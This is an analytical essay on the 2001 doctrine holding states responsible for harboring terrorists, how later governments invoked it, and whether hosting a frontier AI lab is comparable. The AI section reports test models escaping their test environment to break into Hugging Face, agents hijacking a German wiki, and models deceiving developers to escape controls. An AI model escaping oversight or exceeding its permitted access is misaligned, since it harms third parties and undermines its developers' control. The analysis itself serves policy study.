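The doctrine's record of compelling states that already hosted terrorists to stop is mixed and on the whole poor. Its best result was Pakistan's pursuit of al Qaeda, but Pakistan did not pursue the groups it valued. Earlier experience would predict roughly this record. Robert Art and Patrick Cronin, whose figures Jentleson and Whytock cite, calculated that coercive diplomacy succeeded in only 32 percent of the cases they and an earlier team had studied. The clearest successes with hosts were Syria's expulsion of Öcalan in 1998 and Libya's surrender of the Lockerbie suspects in 1999. Both came from limited demands on governments that could meet them and expected to survive. Bush's general principle set no such limits. It failed against Iran and Syria and may have made matters worse. Both governments saw their client groups as protection from the United States and Israel.

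The broad fall in state-sponsored terrorism does not show whether the doctrine reduced state support. The fall began around 1990, and nobody has yet separated the doctrine's effect from that of the end of the Cold War.

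## Other governments that adopted the doctrine

Bush meant his principle as a warning to other governments, but they could also invoke it themselves. No American text gave the United States alone the right to hold hosts responsible, and the Security Council had ordered every state to deny terrorists a safe haven. A government with rebels across its border could now present an old local conflict as part of a worldwide campaign. Russia did so on the first anniversary of the attacks.

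### Russia and Georgia in 2002

The Pankisi Gorge is a valley about eleven miles long in Georgia, near the Russian region of Chechnya. When Russia sent troops to fight Chechnya's separatists in late 1999, up to 6,000 Chechens fled to the gorge, according to Nichol's *Georgia's Pankisi Gorge* (2003), a report for the US Congress. Georgia let former rebel fighters live there as long as they stayed inactive. It had little control over the valley anyway, and some Georgians may have seen the refugees as leverage against Russia, which supported separatists inside Georgia.

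From 1999 onward, Russia asked Georgia to let Russian troops pursue rebels across the border. In July 2002, sixty guerrillas attacked Russian forces just north of the border. On 23 August, aircraft bombed Georgian territory. Russia denied responsibility, but the US State Department blamed Russia and deplored "the violation of Georgia's sovereignty", according to Civil Georgia's *State Department Comments on President Putin's Statement* (2002).

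President Vladimir Putin made Russia's case against Georgia in a statement on 11 September 2002, which Russia's ambassador to the United Nations circulated the next day (Lavrov, 2002, *Letter dated 11 September 2002 from the Permanent Representative*). Putin complained of territories whose governments were "unable or unwilling to counteract the terrorist threat". He claimed that people who had helped prepare the September 11 attacks were entrenched in Georgia, along with the bombers of Russian apartment buildings, and demanded that Georgia extradite them at once. He said Russia reserved its right of self-defense under article 51 if Georgia kept ignoring resolution 1373 and did not stop the raids. He asked his general staff to report on possible strikes against "reliably identified terrorist bases", but added that none of this would be necessary if Georgia's leaders controlled their territory.

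Putin made a more complete argument than Bush had a year before. He named a wrong, said that Georgian officials had moved from denying the terrorists' presence to admitting it, and described three years of requests. He departed from the full harboring argument on capacity, because he counted Georgia's weakness against the country. He also proposed a narrower penalty than Bush had, threatening the bases but not the Georgian government.

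Georgia's president, Eduard Shevardnadze, replied four days later in a text sent to the United Nations (Adamia, 2002, *Identical letters dated 15 September 2002 from the Permanent Representative of Georgia*). He accused Putin of confusing cause and effect. Applying Putin's own formula to Russia, he argued that the fighters were in Georgia because Russian forces "could not or would not" keep their war inside Russia. He also argued that article 51 did not apply because Georgia had not attacked Russia. He offered to let experts from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including Russians, visit any site at any time.

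*Washington criticizes Putin's threat to Georgia* (Transitions, 2002) reported that the United States took "strong exception" to the threat and opposed unilateral action in Georgia. The chairman of the OSCE urged both countries to avoid anything that might raise tensions. But American officials could hardly reject Putin's reasoning outright, because they too believed al Qaeda had people in the gorge. Nichol notes that this created a dilemma for a US policy that "holds governments responsible for terrorists operating on their territories". On 24 September Secretary of State Colin Powell said that the United States "would not lecture to the Russians" about self-defense, although he doubted a brief use of force would solve the problem.

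In practice the United States treated Georgia as a weak state that needed help, and was already spending $64 million to train up to 2,000 Georgian troops and officers. Georgia sent forces into the gorge in late August and stepped up its operations in September. On 6 October the Russian and Georgian presidents agreed on border cooperation and a joint early-warning system, and Russia did not invade.

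Putin's factual claims were stronger than Georgia had admitted. By early 2003, new evidence suggested that Chechen rebels and 80 to 100 foreign fighters had set up at least two training camps in the gorge in 1999 and controlled it by 2002. Shevardnadze said he had made "a big mistake" in ignoring the threat. Russia's pressure probably helped change Georgian policy, although most of the fighters had quietly left before Georgian troops arrived.

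### Israel's strike on Syria in 2003

On 4 October 2003 a Palestinian suicide bomber killed 19 people in a restaurant in Haifa, Israel. Islamic Jihad, an armed group with headquarters in Damascus, claimed responsibility. The next day Israeli aircraft bombed a site at Ein Saheb, northwest of Damascus, which Israel called a training camp and Syria called a civilian site. Syria reported only physical damage and asked the Security Council to meet.

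The record of the UN Security Council's *4836th meeting* (2003) shows that Israel relied on the rules of 2001 to defend its strike on Syria. Its ambassador, Dan Gillerman, listed the "safe harbour, training facilities, funding and logistical support" that Syria gave to terrorist groups, then cited resolution 1373 and article 51. He compared Syria's request for a debate to the Taliban asking for one, and said the Council had endorsed such defensive measures on other occasions. Syria's delegate, Faisal Mekdad, did not answer the charge about the groups in Damascus, but spoke about Israel's occupation of Arab land and called the strike terrorism.

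If Gillerman's account was even roughly right, Syria was an active sponsor, and the case against it was much stronger than the one against Georgia, but it persuaded few members of the Council. At least eight of the other fourteen, including Spain, France, China and Mexico, called the strike a breach of international law or the Charter. Britain called the strike "unacceptable" but said that those able to act against terrorists had a heavy responsibility to do so. Russia urged restraint and did not call the strike unlawful, perhaps because Putin had claimed a similar right a year earlier.

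John Negroponte, who had signed the American letter justifying the war in Afghanistan, now presided over the Council. Speaking for the United States, he did not criticize Israel and told Syria to "cease harbouring terrorist groups". On 6 October, according to the White House (2003), Bush said that Israel "must not feel constrained" in defending itself, though the two governments had agreed to avoid raising tensions. RFE/RL (2003) reported that much of the world, including Secretary-General Annan, condemned the strike. But the Council adjourned without voting on Syria's draft resolution, according to Dawn's *Israel must not feel constrained*.

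### Colombia's raid into Ecuador in 2008

The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a left-wing guerrilla army, had a camp in Ecuador about 1,800 meters from the border. On 1 March 2008 Colombia bombed it and sent in troops by helicopter. The attack killed the FARC's second-in-command, Raúl Reyes, and about 20 others, and the troops took three computers.

Colombia's position on whether Ecuador was to blame changed within a day. Colombia apologized in the *Reply of the Ministry of External Affairs to the Government of Ecuador*, dated 2 March, and wrote that Reyes had operated from Ecuador secretly and "without the consent of its Government", which would make Ecuador another victim. A day later Colombia's Ministry of External Affairs (2008) said it was concerned about possible agreements between the FARC and the governments of Ecuador and Venezuela, which would violate the ban on sheltering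 terrorists. The ministry had the seized computers by then and may have learned something new from them, but it had also just learned how angry Ecuador was and may have been responding to that.

Colombia also changed its account of the raid. It first said that guerrillas in Ecuador had fired on its helicopters and that its forces had shot back. It later told investigators from the Organization of American States (OAS) that it had decided to bomb the camp after learning that Reyes was there (Vieira, 2008, *OAS Rejects Military Incursion*). Ecuador's foreign minister, María Isabel Salvador, called the raid "a planned and deliberate attack" and said the guerrillas had been asleep, IPS reported. Ecuador and Venezuela broke off relations with Colombia and moved troops to their borders.

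The OAS had a stricter rule than the United Nations. Under its charter, a country's territory is inviolable "on any grounds whatever", although another article allows self-defense. On 5 March 2008, the member states found in *CP/RES. 930 (1632/08)* that Colombia had violated Ecuador's sovereignty, and sent a commission to both countries. Venezuela's delegate claimed that around 25 delegations wanted to condemn Colombia, according to an American diplomatic cable published by the Colombian magazine Semana.

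On 18 March the foreign ministers voted to "reject" the raid, a weaker word than the "condemn" Ecuador had asked for, and imposed no sanctions. MercoPress' *Ecuador and Colombia express satisfaction with OAS resolution* (2008) quotes the resolution's main paragraphs. The ministers noted Colombia's full apology and its pledge not to repeat the raid "under any circumstances", and restated every member's commitment to fight irregular armed groups. The United States refused to accept the paragraph rejecting the raid, arguing that Colombia had a right to defend itself.

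Colombia is a poor precedent for the doctrine. Its government killed the man it wanted, but avoided punishment by apologizing and promising never to do it again. A government that believed it had acted legally would not normally make that promise.

### India's "new normal" in 2025

India came closest to repeating Bush's sentence. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed groups based in Pakistan, expelled Pakistani diplomats and suspended a treaty on sharing the Indus rivers. Pakistan denied involvement and offered to take part in a neutral investigation. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir in Operation Sindoor.

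India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said Pakistan had taken "no demonstrable step" against terrorist infrastructure in the two weeks since the Pahalgam attack, according to Deccan Herald's *Indian military carried out 'measured, non-escalatory' strike to deter any further attacks* (2025). This argument relies on Pakistan's refusal to act, though India had set no public terms that Pakistan could have accepted. In the transcript published by the Embassy of India, Hanoi, *Press briefing by India's Foreign Secretary* (2025), Misri claimed a right to "respond and pre-empt as well as deter". He also quoted a Security Council statement that the attack's "sponsors" should answer for it, but the Council had not named Pakistan as one.

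Pakistan called India's strikes an act of war and responded with artillery and drones. The fighting lasted four days, and each country attacked the other's military bases before a ceasefire on 10 May. Most governments asked both sides for restraint and avoided saying whether the strikes were legal. Israel supported India's right to defend itself, while Turkey sided with Pakistan.

Two days after the ceasefire, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced a general policy. In the English text from the Indian Prime Minister's Office, he promised a response to any terrorist attack, rejected "nuclear blackmail", and said India would not differentiate between "the government sponsoring terrorism and the masterminds of terrorism." According to The Week's *Operation Sindoor new policy against terror* (2025), he called this "the new normal" and said India had only suspended its operations and that what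 it did next would depend on Pakistan's behavior.

Modi's rule covers fewer states than Bush's, because it applies only to governments that sponsor terrorism, not to those that merely harbor terrorists. It is also more dangerous to apply, since Pakistan has nuclear weapons. India's first strikes did not fully match the rule, which treats a sponsoring government as no different from the terrorists. Officials stressed that they had hit terrorist sites and called the action "measured" and "non-escalatory". India attacked Pakistan's armed forces only once the two militaries were fighting each other.

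### Israel's strike on Doha

Israel invoked the American example most directly after its strike in Qatar, which was also its least successful. On 9 September 2025, Israeli aircraft bombed a building in Doha where Hamas leaders were discussing an American ceasefire proposal for Gaza. The strike killed five lower-ranking Hamas members and a Qatari security officer, but the main targets survived.

The next day Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu compared the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 to September 11. He argued that Israel had done what the United States did when it pursued al Qaeda in Afghanistan and killed bin Laden in Pakistan, and he cited the Security Council's ban on harboring terrorists. He told Qatar and every other country harboring terrorists to expel them or bring them to justice, and said Israel would do so if they did not. Israel made this demand after it had attacked, whereas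 in 2001 the United States made its demands first.

Qatar had openly hosted Hamas since 2012. But it had opened the Hamas office at the request of the United States, which wanted a channel to the group, and Israel had used Qatar as a mediator. Because Israel's main ally had approved the arrangement, Qatar had a good answer to the charge that it shared Hamas's guilt. Qatar's prime minister called Israel's strike "state terrorism".

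The Security Council condemned the strike without naming Israel, and President Trump said he was very unhappy about it. Netanyahu had asked for the treatment that the United States received in 2001. But on 29 September he telephoned Qatar's prime minister from the White House, apologized, and promised not to attack Qatar again, which was much the same assurance that Colombia had given. Two days later Trump signed an order pledging to defend Qatar.

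### Pakistan's war on the Taliban

By 2025 Pakistan was accusing Afghanistan of harboring militants, as the United States had accused Pakistan. It wanted Afghanistan's Taliban government to act against the Pakistani Taliban (TTP), and bombed Afghan territory several times from 2022 onward. In October 2025 explosions in Kabul, which the Afghan government blamed on Pakistan, led to a week of border fighting. Qatar and Turkey arranged a ceasefire, but the talks that followed broke down over the TTP.

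In 2026 Pakistan declared "open war" and increased its air strikes, some of them on Taliban targets. According to Foreign Policy In Focus, an American journal, one strike on Kabul reportedly hit a drug rehabilitation center and killed hundreds of patients, and the United Nations asked for an investigation. The Taliban responded by attacking Pakistani border posts. They would not acknowledge that the TTP was in Afghanistan, and accused Pakistan of blaming them for its own security failures.

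Pakistan's factual case is fairly good, since the UN's monitors do not believe the Taliban's denials either. It is less certain whether the Taliban could suppress the TTP, because the two groups fought together for years and some Taliban fighters might join the TTP. Pakistan's legal case is weaker. Foreign Policy In Focus argues that Pakistan has given the Security Council no evidence for its claim of self-defense, and that the help it accuses the Taliban of giving does not meet the World Court's test for an armed attack.

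Pakistan had itself rejected this kind of argument in 2003. In the UN Security Council debate on Israel's strike at Ein Saheb, Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, said that the Charter allowed self-defense only against "a direct act of aggression or use of force". He said Israel was exploiting the campaign against terrorism for other purposes.

The United States has taken Pakistan's side. On 28 and 29 June 2026 Pakistan struck three targets in the Afghan provinces of Paktia, Paktika and Kunar, killing 25 militants by its own count. A few days later the State Department said it "supports Pakistan's right to defend itself against terrorist attacks", according to Geo News' *US supports Pakistan's right to defend after Islamabad struck terrorists in Afghanistan* (2026). The statement did not endorse a war on the Taliban government. It may also have been motivated as much by politics as by principle,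 because US-Pakistani relations had improved under Trump and Pakistan had been mediating in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

### Venezuela, the cartels and the strategy of 2026

The United States itself now seldom uses the argument in its original form. In January 2026, American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela at his compound in Caracas. Trump then declared that the United States would "run" the country (Noury, 2026, *Where Trump has threatened to strike next*). American prosecutors had charged Maduro with narco-terrorism, and the State Department had listed the Cartel de los Soles, an alleged drug network that it said Maduro led, as a terrorist organization.

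On that charge, Maduro's involvement was direction, the highest grade, rather than hosting, and the United States did not need a rule about harboring to justify acting against him. Secretary of State Marco Rubio made a related argument, that the United States would not let its adversaries use the Western Hemisphere as a base of operations, but the official justification was that the raid enforced a criminal indictment.

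The White House published a new counterterrorism strategy on 6 May 2026. In *Remarks At a UN Security Council Briefing*, Bruce (2026), the deputy American ambassador, summarized its three priorities as drug traffickers and gangs, Islamist terrorists, and violent left-wing extremists. She twice came close to the language of the harboring doctrine, saying that the United States would not allow the Americas "to become a sanctuary for those who threaten our security" and that governments had "turned a blind eye" to far-left violence. She did not say that such governments shared the groups' guilt or would suffer the same penalty.

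Her words still allow a harboring argument. Since January 2025 the United States has designated 20 cartels and gangs in the hemisphere as terrorist organizations, several of them Mexican. Once a cartel is legally a terrorist group, a government that fails to suppress it is failing to suppress terrorists on its territory, and Mexico could end up in the position Georgia was in.

### A new rule, or a useful excuse?

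| Case | Host's involvement | Demand before force | Force used | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and Georgia, 2002 | Toleration, with limited capacity | Repeated since 1999 | Air strikes, which Russia denied, and a threat of more | The United States objected; the OSCE urged restraint |
| Israel and Syria, 2003 | Active sponsorship | General calls to stop, without a deadline | One air strike on an alleged camp | Most Council members objected; the United States supported Israel |
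| Colombia and Ecuador, 2008 | None by Colombia's first account, collusion by its second | None that Colombia cited | Bombing and a brief ground raid on one camp | The OAS rejected the raid; the United States dissented |
| India and Pakistan, 2025 | Active sponsorship, which Pakistan denies | No public terms, but a two-week wait | Strikes on nine sites, then four days of fighting | Mostly calls for restraint |
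| Israel and Qatar, 2025 | An open haven, set up at American request | None in public until the next day | One air strike on Hamas leaders | The whole Council condemned it; Israel apologized |
| Pakistan and Afghanistan, 2025–2026 | At least toleration | Repeated for years | Many air strikes, some on Taliban targets | The United States supported Pakistan; the UN sought an inquiry into one strike |

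On one reading, these cases show a new norm forming. Five governments with little in common made similar arguments over more than twenty years. Several cited resolution 1373 or article 51, so they were claiming a legal right, not just pursuing their own interests. Their critics didn't defend sheltering terrorists either. The OAS ministers' resolution rejecting Colombia's raid also restated the duty to fight armed groups, and Britain did something similar over Syria.

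Governments agree about the host's duty, which was fairly well settled before 2001, but they still disagree about the penalty for breaching it. Most of these strikes targeted the armed group, which fits the narrower "unwilling or unable" claim better than Bush's principle. Only Pakistan has deliberately attacked the host government's forces as part of its campaign against the group, and only Modi has made a general statement that a sponsoring government and the terrorists are the same.

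The other reading is that the doctrine provides a pretext, which the world tolerated once for the United States but rejects when anyone else uses it. The apologies to Ecuador and Qatar support this, as does the reaction to the strike on Syria. But "pretext" is not quite fair to the accusers, because their accusations had some basis. Islamic Jihad had its headquarters in Damascus, and the FARC had a camp in Ecuador. Russia may have wanted to blame Georgia for its own failures in Chechnya, as some observers thought, but there were fighters in Georgia, and the Georgian president eventually admitted that he had underestimated the problem.

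American support seems to explain the reactions better than either reading. The United States protected Israel in 2003 and Colombia in 2008, and neither was formally condemned. When it joined the condemnation over Doha, Netanyahu apologized within three weeks. Six cases are too few to prove this, and the hosts also differed in strength and in how many allies they had. But if this is right, it is another reason not to treat silence at the Security Council as acceptance, because the United States can veto a resolution against any government it wants to protect.

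A rule also has to apply to the governments that invoke it, and neither India nor Pakistan would accept that. On 10 November 2025 an explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi killed civilians, and the next day a suicide bomber struck a court complex in Islamabad. The two attacks killed 25 people, according to AsianSIL Voices' *The Attribution Paradox* (2026). Pakistan immediately blamed Indian proxies for the Islamabad bombing without evidence, although a faction of the Pakistani Taliban claimed it. India did not name any state, even though Modi had announced the new normal six months earlier. If both governments had acted on the principle that sponsors and terrorists are the same, each would have had grounds to attack the other that week.

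## Whether hosting a dangerous AI lab resembles harboring

In each of those cases, one government accused another of sheltering people who killed on purpose, whereas a frontier AI lab is a business that does not intend to kill anyone. No author seems to have explicitly applied the 2001 doctrine to AI labs, so the comparison is an inference from the doctrine's logic. Its strength depends on how well a lab fits each of the five conditions.

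The nearest published argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than all of humanity combined. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a web supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine the United States, China, Russia and other powers announcing that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own lives. If a country pressed ahead, the others might have to use force. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 as a precedent. They focus on the project, whoever runs it, and don't ask whether a government shares the guilt of a private lab. Their argument is therefore closer to the White House's 2002 argument about weapons than to Bush's sentence about harboring.

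### The case for carrying the doctrine over

An advocate of the comparison could argue that a lab is building something that could kill far more people abroad than al Qaeda did. Its government can't claim ignorance, because the lab advertises its models and its executives talk openly about the risks. Nor can the government claim it is too weak to act, since it could find the lab, freeze its bank account and cut power to its data centers without starting a civil war. If other countries ask the government to stop the lab and it refuses, it has chosen to expose them to the danger for the sake of its own economy. On this argument, the government has less excuse than the Taliban had, and far less than Lebanon has, for not knowing about the threat or not being able to stop it.

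Another reason to press the government instead of the company is that a lab that stops alone may lose to its competitors. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their foreign rivals than about safety, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). A government can stop every lab on its territory at once, so no domestic competitor gains.

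### A wrong that has not happened yet

The doctrine arose after the September 11 attacks, which killed nearly 3,000 people. No AI lab has done anything comparable. Training a model is legal in the main host states, and no treaty forbids it, although *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft of such a treaty.

A state can be responsible for harm that a legal activity causes across its border, so a lab's lawfulness would not necessarily protect its host. In the early twentieth century, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Smelting was legal. According to *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, the arbitrators held in 1941 that no state may use its territory,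 or permit its use, to cause significant injury in another. Canada paid for the damage, and the smelter stayed open but had to control its fumes. In 2001 the International Law Commission drafted articles on hazardous activities that international law permits. They require a host state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm across its borders, or at least to minimize the risk. The articles cover only physical consequences, so they fit an engineered disease better than a break-in to a computer network.

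Advocates would answer that the possible harm is too large to wait for. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI under the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying measures against irreversible harm.

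If a training run had a 1 percent chance of killing a million people, the expected toll would be 10,000, more than three times that of September 11. That is an excellent reason to regulate the run, but it doesn't show that anyone has committed a wrong on that scale, because in 99 cases out of 100 nobody would die. In 2002 the White House based its case against Iraq on a prediction instead of a past wrong, and the invaders found no stockpiles of the weapons it had predicted. A risk can give the host a duty of care, but it does not seem to meet the first condition of the harboring argument, which concerns something the guests have already done.

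### Knowing about the lab, and knowing about the danger

A government that hosts a frontier AI lab knows that the lab trains powerful models, but it may not know that they are dangerous, because experts disagree about whether they could cause a disaster. The Taliban, by contrast, knew that al Qaeda killed people. As UNIDIR notes, the World Court stressed in the Corfu Channel case that the presence of a danger on a state's territory does not prove that the state knew of it.

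Critics of regulation cite that disagreement. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argues that AI's benefits are certain, that there is no consensus on the existential risk, and that regulators should wait until they know more. In reply, they point to Cass Sunstein, an influential critic of the precautionary principle who still accepts "a large margin of safety" when the outcome could be catastrophic and nobody can estimate its probability. They would also shift the burden of proof to developers, because developers have most of the relevant information.

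A host that pleads uncertainty is hardest to defend when it has preferred not to find out whether a lab is dangerous. A government that weighs disputed evidence in good faith and lets a lab continue is doing nothing like sheltering known killers. CNAS (2025), a Washington research organization, warned that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies, and that their voluntary promises to share information with the US government would probably not be enough. Byman refused to excuse states that had chosen not to build the capacity to act against terrorists, and a state that has chosen not to learn about the danger should not be excused either.

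A foreign government can also establish that a host state knows of a danger by notifying it in writing. In 2021 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed that a state should act against wrongful computer operations from its territory once it is aware of them or "has been notified in good faith". The group did not require states to monitor everything, and the norm is voluntary, though some states regard it as law. After a specific, credible notice, a host could no longer claim ignorance by pointing to the general debate among experts.

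### Stopping a company

A letter from the host government is more likely to stop an AI lab overnight than to stop a militia. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to them. According to Fried's Hudson Institute report *Who Governs the Machine?*, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it had disabled both models for everyone by the next morning. The government lifted the restrictions some weeks later.

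The episode is good evidence that a host can withdraw a finished product, but weaker evidence that it can stop a dangerous experiment, because officials would have to know what was happening inside the lab.

Courts can also limit a government's control over a lab. Earlier in 2026, after Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted lawful use of its models, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the measure, while an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend it. China has more ways to steer a company, including security reviews, model registration and control over computing power. But *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in The Cairo Review, argues that a blunt takeover could drive away the engineers who make China's labs valuable. A host may reasonably dislike these difficulties, but they are much smaller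 than the dangers to Lebanon of fighting Hezbollah. A government can also change its own laws, as the United States eventually did over the IRA.

The more serious limit is that a host's ability to act declines over time. Once a lab publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them, and the host can do nothing about copies abroad. Researchers can also leave, as bin Laden left Sudan, and take their knowledge to a more permissive country. Andrea Miotti, who runs a campaign against superintelligence, points out in the online magazine Persuasion that building it now takes an industrial effort large enough for outsiders to monitor. Better algorithms and smaller hardware could make that effort too small to monitor within a few years. A host is therefore most able to act before a model exists, when there is the least evidence that the model is dangerous.

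A state may still have the capacity to act even if it cannot close a lab. *From Compute to Coercion*, a paper on AI-enabled operations that fall short of war, proposes scaling a state's duty to the severity and likelihood of the harm, what the state knows, and the means reasonably available to it. A government could start by requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, keep records and suspend particular users. A host that could easily impose these requirements but has not done so has a poor excuse, even if it would be unreasonable to expect it to close its largest company.

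### What to ask for, and who may ask

The Security Council demanded that the Taliban hand over Osama bin Laden. It could not make an equivalent demand of a state that hosts an AI lab, because the lab's executives have committed no crime by training a model, and arresting them would leave the model running.

Other governments could ask the host to report accidents that cross its border, admit inspectors, suspend one kind of test, stop training models above a certain size, or close the lab. Refusing to report accidents would suggest that the host was hiding something, but refusing to close a lab would prove much less, because the host might only disagree about the risk. All refusals count equally under the fourth condition, so a government that wanted to make a case against a host could start with an impossible demand, roughly as Austria-Hungary did with Serbia.

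Who is complaining matters more here than it did in 2001. A country that a model has already harmed is entitled to an answer, while one that merely fears harm has a weaker claim. A country with its own labs also has an obvious commercial and military motive for wanting its competitor to stop. Part of the American industry already objects to domestic controls, arguing that free Chinese models would make the controls useless, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It would object far more to a demand from Beijing. The complaining government could best answer suspicions about its motives by accepting the same limit on its own labs and letting the other side check. Yudkowsky and Soares's coalition would do this, because all its members would accept the same limit. A Security Council demand would carry more authority, but the two main host states could veto it.

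Foreign governments may not need to go through the host state to put pressure on an AI lab. Bush threatened states because he thought he could not deter al Qaeda, whereas AI companies have customers, offices and money abroad. After news broke in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, members of the European Parliament wanted the EU's AI Office to "use its new powers" (Benton, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*). The EU can regulate a company that sells there, and could ultimately bar it from the market. This removes much of the reason for threatening the host, except where a lab sells nothing abroad or where the danger comes from models it has not released.

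### Punishing a host when everyone uses the product

Frontier labs supply models to much of the world, whereas al Qaeda had nothing to offer Bush's allies. When Anthropic's models became unavailable in June, European governments worried less about the risk Washington had cited than about how easily Washington could cut them off. A French government advisory council called the cutoff "the materialization of the kill switch", Fried reports. A European government that punished the United States for hosting a lab might lose models that its own companies depend on. American dependence on Pakistan's roads protected Pakistan from American anger in much the same way.

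The shared benefits show that the host has an ordinary motive, prosperity, which it would have whether or not the lab was dangerous. They do not settle whether a penalty would be fair, because a farmer in a country with little use for AI could die in an AI-made epidemic as easily as a programmer in Paris, without ever having been asked to accept the risk.

A host state's involvement in a lab could grow enough to change the state's legal position. President Trump has shown interest in public stakes in leading labs, according to The Cairo Review, which also cites reports that the National Security Agency used Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A government that funds a lab, owns part of it and gives it tasks has moved some way from hosting toward active sponsorship. If officials directed a model to attack a foreign network, the attack would be the state's own act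 under the ordinary rules, without any need for a theory of harboring. A small shareholding would not make the state responsible for an accident in a test it had not ordered.

Applied literally, the fifth condition might also mean only that a host must pay compensation, and it is unclear under which law. Bush's promise to treat hosts like the terrorists was frightening because of what he meant to do to the terrorists, but a lab whose model causes damage by accident faces much less. An AI is not a legal person, so when it breaks into a computer there may be no human with the guilty mind that serious crimes require. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, concludes that no existing offense squarely fits. Civil claims for cross-border harm are not much clearer, and Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes the rules on compensation and responsibility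 as underdeveloped. Canada's obligations over the Trail smelter, to pay for the damage and control the source, seem a better model for a host of AI labs than the invasion of Afghanistan.

### Intent, openness and regulation at home

Al Qaeda killed people deliberately. If a lab's model kills people, the cause will probably be misuse or the lab's carelessness. The law punishes carelessness that kills, but nearly always less severely than murder. Slabe proposes a new crime for cases where a company's AI causes serious harm, with a defense for companies that can prove they took reasonable precautions. A rule for states could have the same structure, though the 2001 doctrine allowed no such defense. The harm would put the host state under suspicion, and the state would clear itself by showing what it had done to prevent the harm.

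Intent also affects whether threats are needed. A lab's managers do not want a catastrophe that would ruin them, so better information or stricter inspections may be enough to change their behavior. Inspections would not have stopped bin Laden, because he intended to kill people.

Labs also operate in the open. Syria denied for years that Öcalan was in Damascus, while governments with frontier labs boast about them. Openness makes it harder for a host to claim ignorance later, but it is also some evidence of good faith, because the host is not hiding the activity from the countries it might hurt. Taxing a lab at the same rate as every other company is not sponsorship, though a special exemption would look more like support.

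Finally, a host may regulate its labs, unlike a government that ignores terrorists on its territory. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". Whether such laws answer the charge of toleration depends on which incidents they catch, and events in the summer of 2026 tested this.

### What the US government knew and owed in July 2026

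In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

The Federal Bureau of Investigation heard about the break-in at Hugging Face before OpenAI knew its agent was responsible. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, which relies on Reuters, OpenAI realized this only on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI told the public five days later. By 23 July, Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026)).

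There is no public sign that officials had a specific warning. But they knew OpenAI's models were powerful, because the government had asked the company to delay releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as Lawfare noted. The delay did not prevent the harm, which came from testing inside the company. OpenAI had much better information. According to its own technical report, summarized in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks.

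Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so American law largely determined what the government owed the company. The German wiki is a better test of what the United States owed other countries. OpenAI's agents had hijacked the site earlier in 2026, and OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it (Nolan (2026)). Damage to one website is probably too small to count as significant harm between states, and nobody has reported that Germany had warned Washington. The United States therefore probably broke no duty to Germany. It would have less excuse in another such case, because it now knows that labs can lose control of models during tests. Anthropic found three intrusions of its own when it reviewed its records after the Hugging Face breach, and Meta made a similar disclosure.

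The domestic reporting rules were limited. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), the lawyers Arnold and Llerena compare the event with the three state laws, of which only California's was then in force. All three laws define a critical safety incident by the same four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if the evaluation was not designed to produce that behavior and the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the law arguably did not require a report. They object that reporting is meant to establish whether an incident was that serious, so it makes little sense to require proof first.

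Federal rules did not fill the gap. The Trump administration's new framework for advanced models contained no process for public incident reports, and Congress had passed no law requiring them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI did report the event to the European AI Office, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out, but American regulators may have had no power to demand such a report.

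About seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models, which suggests the agencies could not do so adequately before. The United States could control the lab and knew of the risk in general terms. But the harm was modest and the country had not refused any foreign demand, so a charge of harboring would fail on the first and fourth conditions. It would be fairer to charge the United States with not trying hard enough to learn more about the risk.

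### Three invented hosts

Suppose three countries each have one frontier lab.

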